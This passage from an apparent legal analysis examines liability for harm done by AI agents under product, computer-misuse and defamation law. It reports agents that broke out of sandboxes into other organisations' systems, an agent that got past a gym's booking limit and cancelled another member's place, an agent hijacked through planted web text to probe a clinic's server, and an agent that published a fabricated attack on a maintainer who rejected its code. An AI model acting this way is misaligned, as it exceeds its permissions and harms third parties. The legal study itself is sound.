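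The Rhode Island bill is simpler and harsher on this point, since its definition of "developer" includes anyone who fine-tunes an existing model, with no exception for private use. An operator who edits the personality file or adds a skill doesn't change the model's weights, so they wouldn't become a developer, but doing it carelessly could release the real developer from strict liability.

The AI LEAD Act could also make hobbyists liable for models they haven't modified. If the developer is insolvent or outside a court's jurisdiction, the deployer may be liable "to the same extent that the developer would have been liable". If Dana downloads a defective model from a Chinese company that no American court can reach, she could be liable for the defect herself, with a right to reclaim the money from that same company. The bill covers financial injury, so the twelve could use this rule where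 an ordinary negligence claim would fail.

Private users face much less risk under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it covers software, including software used over the internet. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. But the Directive defines both making a product available and putting it into service as commercial activities. Dana could therefore rewrite her agent's personality, install fifty skills and fine-tune the model for her own use without becoming liable under the Directive, though she could become liable if she sold access to the result.

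The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist who publishes a skill for free, and it may protect the developers of a free framework. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells is still liable for defects in that code. The twelve would have no claim even against such a company, because the Directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, and their loss was none of these.

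Member states have to put these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a victim can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. The courts there would have to keep applying the old national law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows.

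## Unauthorised access and the state of mind it requires

The clinic spent $8,000 responding to an intrusion that damaged nothing, and it probably couldn't recover any of that through a negligence claim. Computer misuse law, the criminal and civil rules against accessing or damaging computers without authorisation, allows recovery of this kind of loss more readily. But it also carries prison sentences, so legislators have mostly limited it to people who meant to do something wrong. It may not cover Dana, who was asleep when her agent tested the clinic's server.

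### The American offences

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Four of the offences in section 1030 of title 18 could apply to an agent's actions.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information | Intentional access |
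| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage without authorisation | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and so causing damage | Intentional access and reckless damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and so causing damage and loss | Intentional access; none needed for the damage or loss |

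Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, such as deleting a record. Reading a record isn't damage, but it is enough to "obtain information" under (a)(2)(C).

The offence in the last row imposes strict liability for the damage, but not for the access. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program in 1988 that was supposed to spread quietly. It copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the United States. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction under an earlier version of the act, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to gain access, but not that he intended to do damage. Owners who want their software to get into other people's computers therefore cannot argue in defence that it did more harm than they wanted, though most operators do not want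 such access.

Victims can sue whoever committed the offence, but usually only if it caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offence and assessing the damage, so the clinic's $8,000 would count. No minimum applies if the offence caused physical injury or interfered with someone's medical treatment. The act is a poor fit for the twelve phishing victims, because they lost their money by believing an email and nothing happened to their computers.

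The CFAA also rules out civil claims under the act for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware or software. The clinic therefore couldn't use it to sue Steinberger or Anthropic for making something easy to hijack, although it could still try other laws. The exclusion may not protect Dana, because leaving a control panel open has more to do with setting up software than designing it. But the clinic would first have to show that she committed one of the four offences, and carelessness alone doesn't amount to any of them.

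### Gates and permissions

Courts have had to work out what counts as authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was permitted to obtain the information, even though he did so for an improper reason. A person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The Court compared limits on access to gates that are either up or down, but left open whether a written rule can set such a limit or only a technical barrier can.

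In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power let people manage several social networks in one place, and Facebook users had allowed it to use their accounts. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power got round the block and carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was no longer enough to authorise Power's access after Facebook's letter. It added that breaking a website's terms would not by itself violate the CFAA.

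Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, would decide shared-password cases by what the account holder agreed to. On this approach, someone who borrows a password is authorised only while acting as the account holder's agent. Kerr compares this to lending an employee a house key to feed the pets, where the permission has limits even though the key opens the whole house. An operator's AI agent likewise has credentials that give it more access than its task requires.

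### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first appeal court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent had to decide who was accessing Amazon's site. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's own browser makes every request to Amazon. OpenClaw usually divides the work in much the same way.

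Amazon says it and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it with the Assistant disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not permitted to use the store (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). Perplexity declined to add the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

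On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" of a violation. The order barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that customers' permission for the Assistant to enter their own accounts made no difference, because Amazon had not given permission. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

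On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Chesney had asked whether Perplexity had permission, but the judges first asked whether it had accessed Amazon at all. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. The judges wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so the person who accessed Amazon was the user, with the Assistant's help.

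The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* as a case mainly about authorisation, in which the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for using an AI browser. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused the request on 10 September.

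The judges found only that Amazon would probably lose on this point, and the lawsuit continues. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they did not decide whether anyone lacked authorisation, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, or whether a developer with more control over its agent could count as accessing a site. They also left tort claims open. HaystackID points out that they did not consider a separate CFAA offence of computer fraud, because Amazon hadn't pressed it on appeal.

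### Where the ruling leaves users

Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carries McCarthy's post, asks there whether Perplexity's users are liable if Perplexity is not. It seems perverse that judges who worried about criminalising users also held that the users do the accessing.

Ordinary shopping carries little risk of liability under the CFAA. A customer who sends an agent to Amazon under her own login has permission to be there, and under *Power Ventures* she doesn't violate the CFAA merely by breaking Amazon's terms. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through those terms as a matter of contract. She would be at greater risk, and in a position something like Power's, if Amazon wrote to her personally, withdrew her permission and closed her account, and she then sent the agent back under another name.

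The decision is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own route. The judges described the Assistant as unable to "operate wholly independently" because it relies on "direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026), though they qualified this with "currently". The decision can be read as covering only closely directed tools, in which case it has little to do with an agent that starts running at 3am and picks its own websites.

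That reading is doubtful where access is concerned, since the facts that decided the case were about which computer contacted Amazon.

When an agent runs on the operator's own machine, as the Comet user's did, its access to a site is easier to treat as the operator's, however freely the agent chooses its next step. A company is more likely to count as the one accessing the site if the agent runs entirely on the company's servers.

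But access is only one element, and it must be intentional. A Comet user who asks for running shoes on Amazon plainly intends to visit Amazon. The decision is of little help in judging an operator whose agent goes somewhere the operator never mentioned.

### Whose intention counts

Two incidents at AI companies illustrate this problem clearly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, without direct human instruction. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests. Earlier AI-assisted hacking had involved a person who gave the orders or at least took part, but the Hugging Face break-in apparently did not, as Alston & Bird (2026)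 point out.

Above the Law, a legal news site, argued that the CFAA's intent test was met anyway, because the act requires intentional access, not malice, and one model had deliberately used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to reach Hugging Face's servers. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they* replies that the intent has to belong to a defendant, and that "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." A model can't be a defendant, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in.

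The second view is more convincing, particularly now that the Ninth Circuit has called an agent a tool. A tool's goal doesn't become its user's intention merely because the user switched it on. The article overstates one detail, since (a)(5)(A) doesn't mention access, but that offence requires intentional damage, which nobody at OpenAI wanted either. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume that a program intends its foreseeable consequences would supply the missing intention. That presumption is much easier to accept in a claim for damages than in a criminal trial, where someone could go to prison for an intention that nobody had.

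### The gym and the clinic

If American law had applied to the gym, Bird would probably count as the person who accessed its booking system, because the requests came from his machine under his login. It is less certain whether he exceeded his authorised access, because the developers had left out the check on cancellations. In *Van Buren*'s terms the gate was up, meaning that the system did not block him from that function.

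In 2010, Andrew Auernheimer and an associate used a similar flaw to collect about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T. AT&T's website gave out an address to anyone who supplied the right device number, and the pair's program guessed the numbers. Auernheimer was convicted, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court therefore did not decide whether guessing the numbers was unauthorised access.

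The prosecution's best argument against Bird would be the act's definition of exceeding authorised access, which depends on whether a person is "entitled" to obtain or alter the information. Everyone knows that a gym member isn't entitled to cancel someone else's place, and the system's refusal to let one member join a waitlist for another also hinted at this limit. Bird's best reply would be that a criminal statute shouldn't make users guess which actions a website's owner meant to block but didn't. Even if he lost that argument, (a)(2)(C) requires him to have obtained information, and cancelling a place alters information instead. Prosecutors would have to rely on whatever the agent had read about the other member beforehand.

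They would also have to prove intention. If the agent cancelled the place before Bird asked about the waitlist, there is no sign that he intended anything to happen to another member's record. If he asked first, he already knew how the agent had treated the booking limit, which could show recklessness. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and taking it without good reason.

Recklessness is still not enough. The only reckless offence among the four, (a)(5)(B), requires intentional access "without authorization" and does not cover someone who exceeds the access they have. Congress wrote it for outsiders, and Bird had an account. His question may show recklessness, but about an element of the offence that requires intent.

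Bird's clearest instruction to interfere with another member's record was his order to put the stranger back. Carrying out that order meant attempting something the gym's system forbade, and the CFAA covers attempts. It is hard to imagine a prosecutor charging anyone for trying to repair the harm. But under a rule based only on access barriers and instructions, the attempted repair would be more suspect than the original harm.

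A civil claim would fail because the stranger's place had no price and no report suggests that the gym or its software supplier spent $5,000 on the incident.

The clinic has the opposite problem, because its loss is large enough but it has no suitable defendant. Dana never intended to access its server. If she left the control panel open to the internet, she was careless about what strangers might do, but that does not show an intention to access the server herself. The hijacker did intend to access it, and committed the offence through her machine, or at least attempted it if the agent tried to get in and failed. The hijacker may also have committed an offence against Dana, although planting text on a web page for her agent to fetch is an unusual way to access someone's computer.

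Her position would change if she woke at 3am, read the log, understood what the agent was doing and went back to bed. From then on she would know about the intrusion and be able to stop it. A court might still hesitate to call that intentional access, but a jury could infer that she was content for it to continue.

An operator who ordered a break-in might blame the agent, as people accused of hacking have long blamed malware. The operator's own messages are good evidence against a false claim, because agent frameworks normally require written instructions. The same messages could also clear an honest operator.

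### Whether a warning amounts to knowledge

A prosecutor might argue that an operator who has heard that agents sometimes break into computer systems, and still gives an agent broad permissions, knows it will do so.

The argument is strongest when an operator avoids finding out what an agent is doing. American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning of it. An operator who suspects that an agent is getting into other people's accounts and turns off its logs to avoid confirming it could meet that test.

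Running an agent repeatedly also helps the prosecutor's case. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs. If each came from a separate run, about 16% of runs included one, and at that rate the chance of at least one in 20 independent runs is about 97%. Somebody who ran an agent under those conditions every night could be almost certain that it would take an unauthorised action within a month.

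But being almost certain that something will eventually go wrong is different from knowing that a particular act is happening. A delivery company with a thousand vans knows that its drivers will injure somebody this year, but people don't think it injures them knowingly. The Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm suggests limiting this kind of inference to cases where the defendant is substantially certain of harm to a particular victim or a small group. Most tasks at home also give an agent no reason to break into anything.

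Counting news reports as knowledge would also give operators a reason not to read security warnings they ought to read, because an operator who had read them would be easier to convict than one who had not.

General publicity should therefore count as awareness of a risk, which is relevant to recklessness and negligence. An operator's knowledge is much better shown by what their own agent has just done on the same website. Even so, when Bird learned that his agent had got past the booking limit, he learned that it would break the gym's rules, not that it could remove other people. When he heard that it had removed the first person, he told it to undo the removal. If he had replied "now do the next two" instead, his knowledge would have been beyond dispute.

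Even actual knowledge may not be enough under (a)(2)(C). The original law covered people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation, but Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude people who gained access by mistake.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires knowledge more explicitly. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows this at the time. The maximum sentence is two years.

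Section 3 is more serious, with a maximum sentence of ten years. It applies to someone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and either intends to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. Causing an act counts as doing it, so a person can commit the offence through an agent. Recklessness is enough for the impairment, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised.

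Suppose an operator tells an agent to get into a former partner's email account and read the messages, and the agent deletes some of them to hide the access. The operator knew the access was unauthorised and may well have been reckless about the deletion, so section 3 could apply. It would not apply to Dana, who knew of no unauthorised act, or to Bird, unless he knew that moving up the list meant doing something he had no right to do. English courts ask whether a defendant was personally aware of the risk, so an operator who never thought about the risk is not reckless.

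The gym case happened in Australia, where the federal Criminal Code has a similar structure. Section 478.1 makes it an offence to intentionally cause access to restricted data, or modification of it, knowing that the access or modification is unauthorised. Restricted data is data behind an access control such as a login, which probably includes the gym's waitlist. Section 477.2 covers modification of data by someone who knows it is unauthorised and is reckless about whether it will impair access to data or the data's reliability, security or operation. As in Britain, the maximum sentences are two and ten years respectively.

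Under Australian law, a person causes a modification if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. Bird ran the agent and gave it his login, so it is easy to treat him as having caused the cancellation. The mental element is hard to prove. The Code defines knowledge of a result as awareness that it "will exist in the ordinary course of events", and treats awareness of a substantial risk as one part of recklessness. Having read about other people's agents fits awareness of a substantial risk far better than knowledge. On the published facts, Bird probably committed neither offence, even if he asked about the waitlist first.

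American law is harsher than the other two about consequences, because someone who breaks in deliberately is liable under (a)(5)(C) even for damage they could not have expected. It also gives victims a right to sue, which the British act does not. None of the three countries punishes an operator who was merely careless about whether an agent would break in.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, want to change that. They proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September 2026, and Graham reported the next day that they had introduced it. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though the senators could then reintroduce it.

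Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained at the hearing that hacking law might not cover a break-in by an agent because prosecutors have to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley proposed in response to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Criminal penalties for hacking would also clearly apply to anyone who deploys an agent to commit crimes.

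According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the CFAA to create criminal and civil liability. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. An operator would be liable if they knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. The federal and state attorneys general could prosecute.

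These two accounts of the operator's state of mind are hard to reconcile, because "reckless deployment" suggests that taking a serious risk is enough, while 葉's version requires knowledge. A hobbyist could fall under either, since Hawley spoke of users and "operator" ordinarily includes someone running an agent at home. A definition limited to businesses would exclude hobbyists.

If knowledge is required, the bill adds little to hobbyists' liability. Dana knew nothing, and Bird knew at most that his agent broke booking rules. If recklessness is enough, the clinic might recover its $8,000 from Dana, provided she had read the warnings about exposed control panels and left hers open anyway. If she had installed the agent in one evening and never thought about the danger, she would have been careless but probably not reckless. Bird would be at greater risk of liability if he asked about the waitlist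 after learning how the agent had got past the booking limit. A court would still have to decide whether the cancellation was hacking and whether it caused any loss the act recognises.

The developers' test is the stricter of the two in 葉's account, because "should have known" covers a developer who never considered the danger. This makes sense for a company that can test a model before selling it. It would be severe for a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home, if the bill counts that person as a developer, because they could then face a criminal charge for failing to take reasonable precautions. Hawley's own examples were a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank whose customers couldn't withdraw their money, and he blamed the people who made the product.

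## Defamation by an agent whose operator is unknown

An agent with a blog can harm a stranger without breaking into anyone's computer. In February 2026, an agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free and widely used software library for drawing charts. The agent's operator has never disclosed their name, unlike Bird, who told his story under his own.

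### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code, because AI tools have flooded its volunteers with poor contributions. An agent called MJ Rathbun nevertheless offered a small speed improvement through GitHub, the website where programmers share code. Willison noted that it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had written the task for beginners to learn on, and he turned the agent down. It replied with a link to an article about him on its blog.

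The 1,100-word article accused Shambaugh of prejudice, described him as insecure and protecting "his little fiefdom", and used his past contributions to make him look like a hypocrite. He says it also presented invented details as fact. A second post, MJ Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), proposed recording future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later apologised, but the article stayed up.

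The operator came forward six days after the attack, in an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. Shambaugh reproduces much of it. The operator called the project a "social experiment" and said they ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) with its own accounts. They switched between models from several providers so that no company would see everything the agent did. Their messages to it were five to ten words long, and when it reported someone's comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the article or reading it beforehand. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

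They also published the agent's personality file. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" and "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh found no sign of the tricks people normally use to make a model misbehave.

The only evidence for much of this is the operator's own statement. GitHub's public records show the rejected code, the agent's reply and 59 hours of activity, day and night, with the article appearing about eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it instructions at any time. The statement appeared on the blog, so its writer could publish there. No public evidence confirms the use of a virtual machine, the switching between models or the claim that nobody ordered the attack. The agent had posted a matching but incomplete copy of the personality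 file on the blog, but this is weak evidence because the operator could post there too.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He asked the operator to shut the agent down. Activity on its GitHub account has stopped, but the agent could still be running under another name.

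### Fact, opinion and invention

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, a claimant in the United States must prove that the defendant made a false and damaging factual claim, that someone else received it, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm resulted.

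Shambaugh calls the article defamatory, but most of what he quotes from it is probably opinion. The accusation that he is insecure can't be proved or disproved, and American courts generally protect harsh conclusions drawn from facts that readers can check. The article's claim that he rejected the code because it came from an AI is roughly true. Its claim that he hid other bots' comments can be checked, but would do little harm to his reputation even if it were false. The invented details are his strongest basis for a defamation claim, provided they were damaging as well as false.

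English law could be less favourable to the operator. The honest opinion defence in section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013 fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. A separate rule covers people who publish another person's opinion, but an agent isn't a person. An operator who never read the article held no opinion of Shambaugh, so claiming to have known nothing about it could lose them the defence.

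The other requirements are easier to examine with a plainer lie, such as an agent's false claim that a maintainer took bribes to approve unsafe code.

The operator might argue that nobody takes an AI's word as fact. This argument worked for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*). The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken this as fact, because he had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew the system's limits. Law, disrupted's *Defamation and AI* suggests that this reasoning may not survive an appeal in such a case.

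This argument would help the operator of a blogging agent much less, because visitors to a blog don't get those warnings. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. A German court also rejected a similar argument in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier reports that Google had argued that users could check for themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly.

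### Publishing what nobody read

In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to anyone other than its target. A person can do this "intentionally or by a negligent act", according to the second Restatement of Torts, as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They needn't have written the words. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 1983 Georgia case about a telephone company whose directory misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

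Unlike the telephone company, which knew it was publishing a directory entry for the shop, the operator of the bribery agent may not know that the article exists. But they set up the blog, gave the agent the means to post and told it not to ask first, and a court could call that a negligent act of communication.

English courts may treat an operator as a publisher only if they were knowingly involved in publishing the relevant words. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), the High Court held that internet providers had not published their customers' posts because they lacked this involvement. The operator of an agent is far more involved than an internet provider, but is not knowingly involved in publishing the particular words.

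According to *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026), an individual in Canada who gives an agent its role and objectives, or leaves out safeguards, might count as having assisted in publishing its defamatory statements. Canadian claimants don't have to prove carelessness, so the operator's liability could depend largely on whether such conduct counts as assisting publication.

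### A combative agent with a blog

In the United States, a private person usually has to prove that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. An operator who never read the article had no doubts about it, so a public figure's claim could fail, although the same inattention could help a private person prove negligence. Shambaugh was probably a private figure when the agent attacked him, and defendants can't turn people into public figures by defaming them.

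The activist Robby Starbuck is trying another way to prove actual malice in a lawsuit against Google. His theory, which Calvert (2026) calls "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, relies on a chatbot's allegedly incriminating output about its maker. Such output may be unreliable. The agent MJ Rathbun commented that its operator had told it only after the incident to stop arguing with maintainers, but it also claimed to have deployed itself.

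Giving an agent a combative personality isn't careless in itself, since many people want an assistant with strong opinions. But this agent also had a public blog and a task in which strangers would regularly reject its work, and the operator says nobody read its posts before they were published. An operator who set this up could foresee that the agent might abuse someone who rejected its work. An accusation of bribery is harder to foresee, though a model that invents details could easily invent a damaging one.

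Reading 1,100 words takes about five minutes. The operator explained that the blog let them read what the agent was doing instead of getting messages. A private page would have done that equally well. Under Hand's formula, it is hard to excuse omitting a precaution that takes almost no effort.

The operator may not have written the whole personality file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. If the agent added those lines, the operator was at fault for not checking the file, which is only slightly better than writing them.

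Yao, discussing the incident, would base the operator's liability on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. The main liability might still fall on the developer. The Daily Record (2025) quotes a similar suggestion that courts might consider what the developers of a fairly autonomous AI knew or should have known. Since several models were in use, a court would first have to find out which one wrote the article.

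### After the operator finds out

The operator's position is much worse once they know about the article. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who compares leaving up one's own libel to leaving defamatory graffiti on one's property. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone wrote a message about a woman on the toilet wall of a California bar. Her husband complained, but the bartender was busy and the message was still there later that evening. An appeals court held that a jury could find the bar's owners had republished it.

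The operator says that MJ Rathbun told them about the bad reaction after it had posted the link to its article, and that they replied only, "you should act more professional". If they opened the link, they chose to leave the article up from then on, since deleting a web page takes a minute and their later statement shows they had access to the blog. If they heard about the reaction and didn't look, that was careless too.

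The same would apply to the bribery article. A complaint from the maintainer wouldn't prove that the operator knew the accusation was false, but leaving the article up without checking would start to look reckless. If the operator wasn't responsible for the original publication, they should owe damages only for harm that occurred after they found out about it.

### Companies and hobbyists

Rulings against companies are of some help to a person defamed by a hobbyist's agent, because they show that courts will attribute a machine's words to a person or company. But the German court's reasoning may not extend to hobbyists, because it called Google's summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", and a hobbyist's agent may not be part of any business.

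Fault may also be judged differently for a hobbyist than for a company. According to the law firm Benesch, OpenAI's expert testified in *Walters* that the company "leads the AI industry" in trying to reduce mistaken output, and the court found no negligence. A hobbyist has no such programme and a court wouldn't expect one, but it could reasonably expect the hobbyist to read a post before it went out. A blogging agent also addresses the public without being asked, whereas ChatGPT was answering one man's question.

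There are few rulings on AI defamation to draw on. Technology companies settle most American claims because they fear setting a precedent, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). A hobbyist who runs an agent has less reason to worry about precedent and may be unable to afford a settlement.

Walters also lost because he couldn't show recoverable damages. The only person who received the accusation had decided it was false. Tedone notes that a claim on the same facts would probably fail in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to reputation. Shambaugh has better evidence of harm, since some readers believed the article. But he quickly published his own account and thinks it worked, which weakens a claim by limiting the harm to his reputation. American law usually requires a private claimant in his position to prove actual injury, which can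 include distress and lost standing as well as lost income.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects users of online services as well as the companies that run them. Courts may not treat either as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider". The operator is a user, so the defence depends on whether someone else provided the article. The statute defines a content provider as a person or entity responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

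The operator would have a weak case for naming the agent itself as the article's author, particularly if courts regard it as a tool. The operator could instead name the model provider, whose model composed every sentence. If a court agreed, the operator might be immune even after learning of the article, because American courts have long held that a complaint doesn't end this immunity.

This argument is probably too generous to the operator, who gave the agent its character and told it to blog. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied a website immunity for content it had helped to develop. The test was whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. An operator who told the agent to hit back at critics would meet that test more easily than one who told it to blog about code. *Defamation and AI* treats whether section 230 applies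 to AI output as unresolved even for platforms.

The section protects GitHub, which hosted the blog, much more clearly, so an American victim can't simply sue the host. In England, a website operator can lose its statutory defence if the victim can't identify the author and the operator doesn't respond properly to a complaint.

### Finding the operator

During the same affair, the news site Ars Technica published quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. He knew whom to complain to, and Ars withdrew the story and admitted the error. But he could only appeal for MJ Rathbun's unknown operator to come forward. He wrote that finding out whose computer an agent runs on is impossible in practice. A court, however, can demand records that he couldn't see.

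In the United States, the victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to the platform. GitHub, for example, might have an email address and the IP addresses used to access the account. An IP address can lead to a home internet provider, or to a company that rents out virtual machines and keeps payment details.

Model providers may also be able to identify the operator, because they bill their customers and may still have the requests that produced the article. If the operator switches between providers, no single provider sees all of the agent's activity, but one card payment can be enough to supply a name. English courts can order a company that got mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose who did it. Such an order is called a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, after a 1974 case.

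The victim has to act quickly because companies routinely delete old logs and many American states allow only a year to sue for defamation. For an article published on 11 February 2026, that year ends in February 2027.

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so American judges don't unmask a speaker merely because someone feels insulted. Under *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey decision that many courts follow, the claimant must try to notify the speaker, identify the exact words and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to stay anonymous. Shambaugh might never learn the operator's name this way, because so much of the article is opinion. The maintainer would have a better chance, because a claimant can deny a bribe under oath.

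Opposing the order would be awkward for the operator. If the agent wrote the article unprompted, the operator has no speech of their own to protect. Claiming the article as their speech would come close to admitting that they published it.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, are more pessimistic. They drew up 20 questions to detect conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system, however hard people try. They applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. One was that the agent had a recognisable identity but its operator did not. But public documents can't show what GitHub's or a model provider's private records would reveal, and Shambaugh's posts don't mention any attempt to get them.

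If the operator runs an open model at home, there are no model provider's records to consult. The agent still needs an internet connection and an account to publish from, and an ordinary home connection can be traced to a household. The subscriber may be the operator's parent or flatmate, so the victim would need more evidence to identify the operator, perhaps from the computer itself.

An operator usually can't be traced if they also sign up with a throwaway email address and connect through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. No company then has a record linking the account to a person, so a court order would uncover nothing. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents traceable to their operators, but someone this careful could try to evade those too. The victim then has only the clues the operator gives away. Shambaugh found a few about the location and background of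 MJ Rathbun's operator, but chose not to publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

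## What terms of service assign to the user

Most companies that hold records about an operator also have a contract with the operator. People accept these contracts by ticking a box or using the service, and few read them. Nearly all the contracts make the user responsible for whatever an agent does. This matters a good deal between the user and the company, but much less to a stranger the agent has harmed.

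### Four contracts for one agent

A single run of an agent can fall under four sets of terms. The agent MJ Rathbun used models from several providers, ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine and posted on GitHub. Its operator had a contract with each model provider, a licence for the agent framework and an account with the platform. If the operator rented the virtual machine, they also had a contract with a hosting company. Simmons & Simmons' *Moltbook & OpenClaw* warns that the outside models may process or store an operator's data under their own terms.

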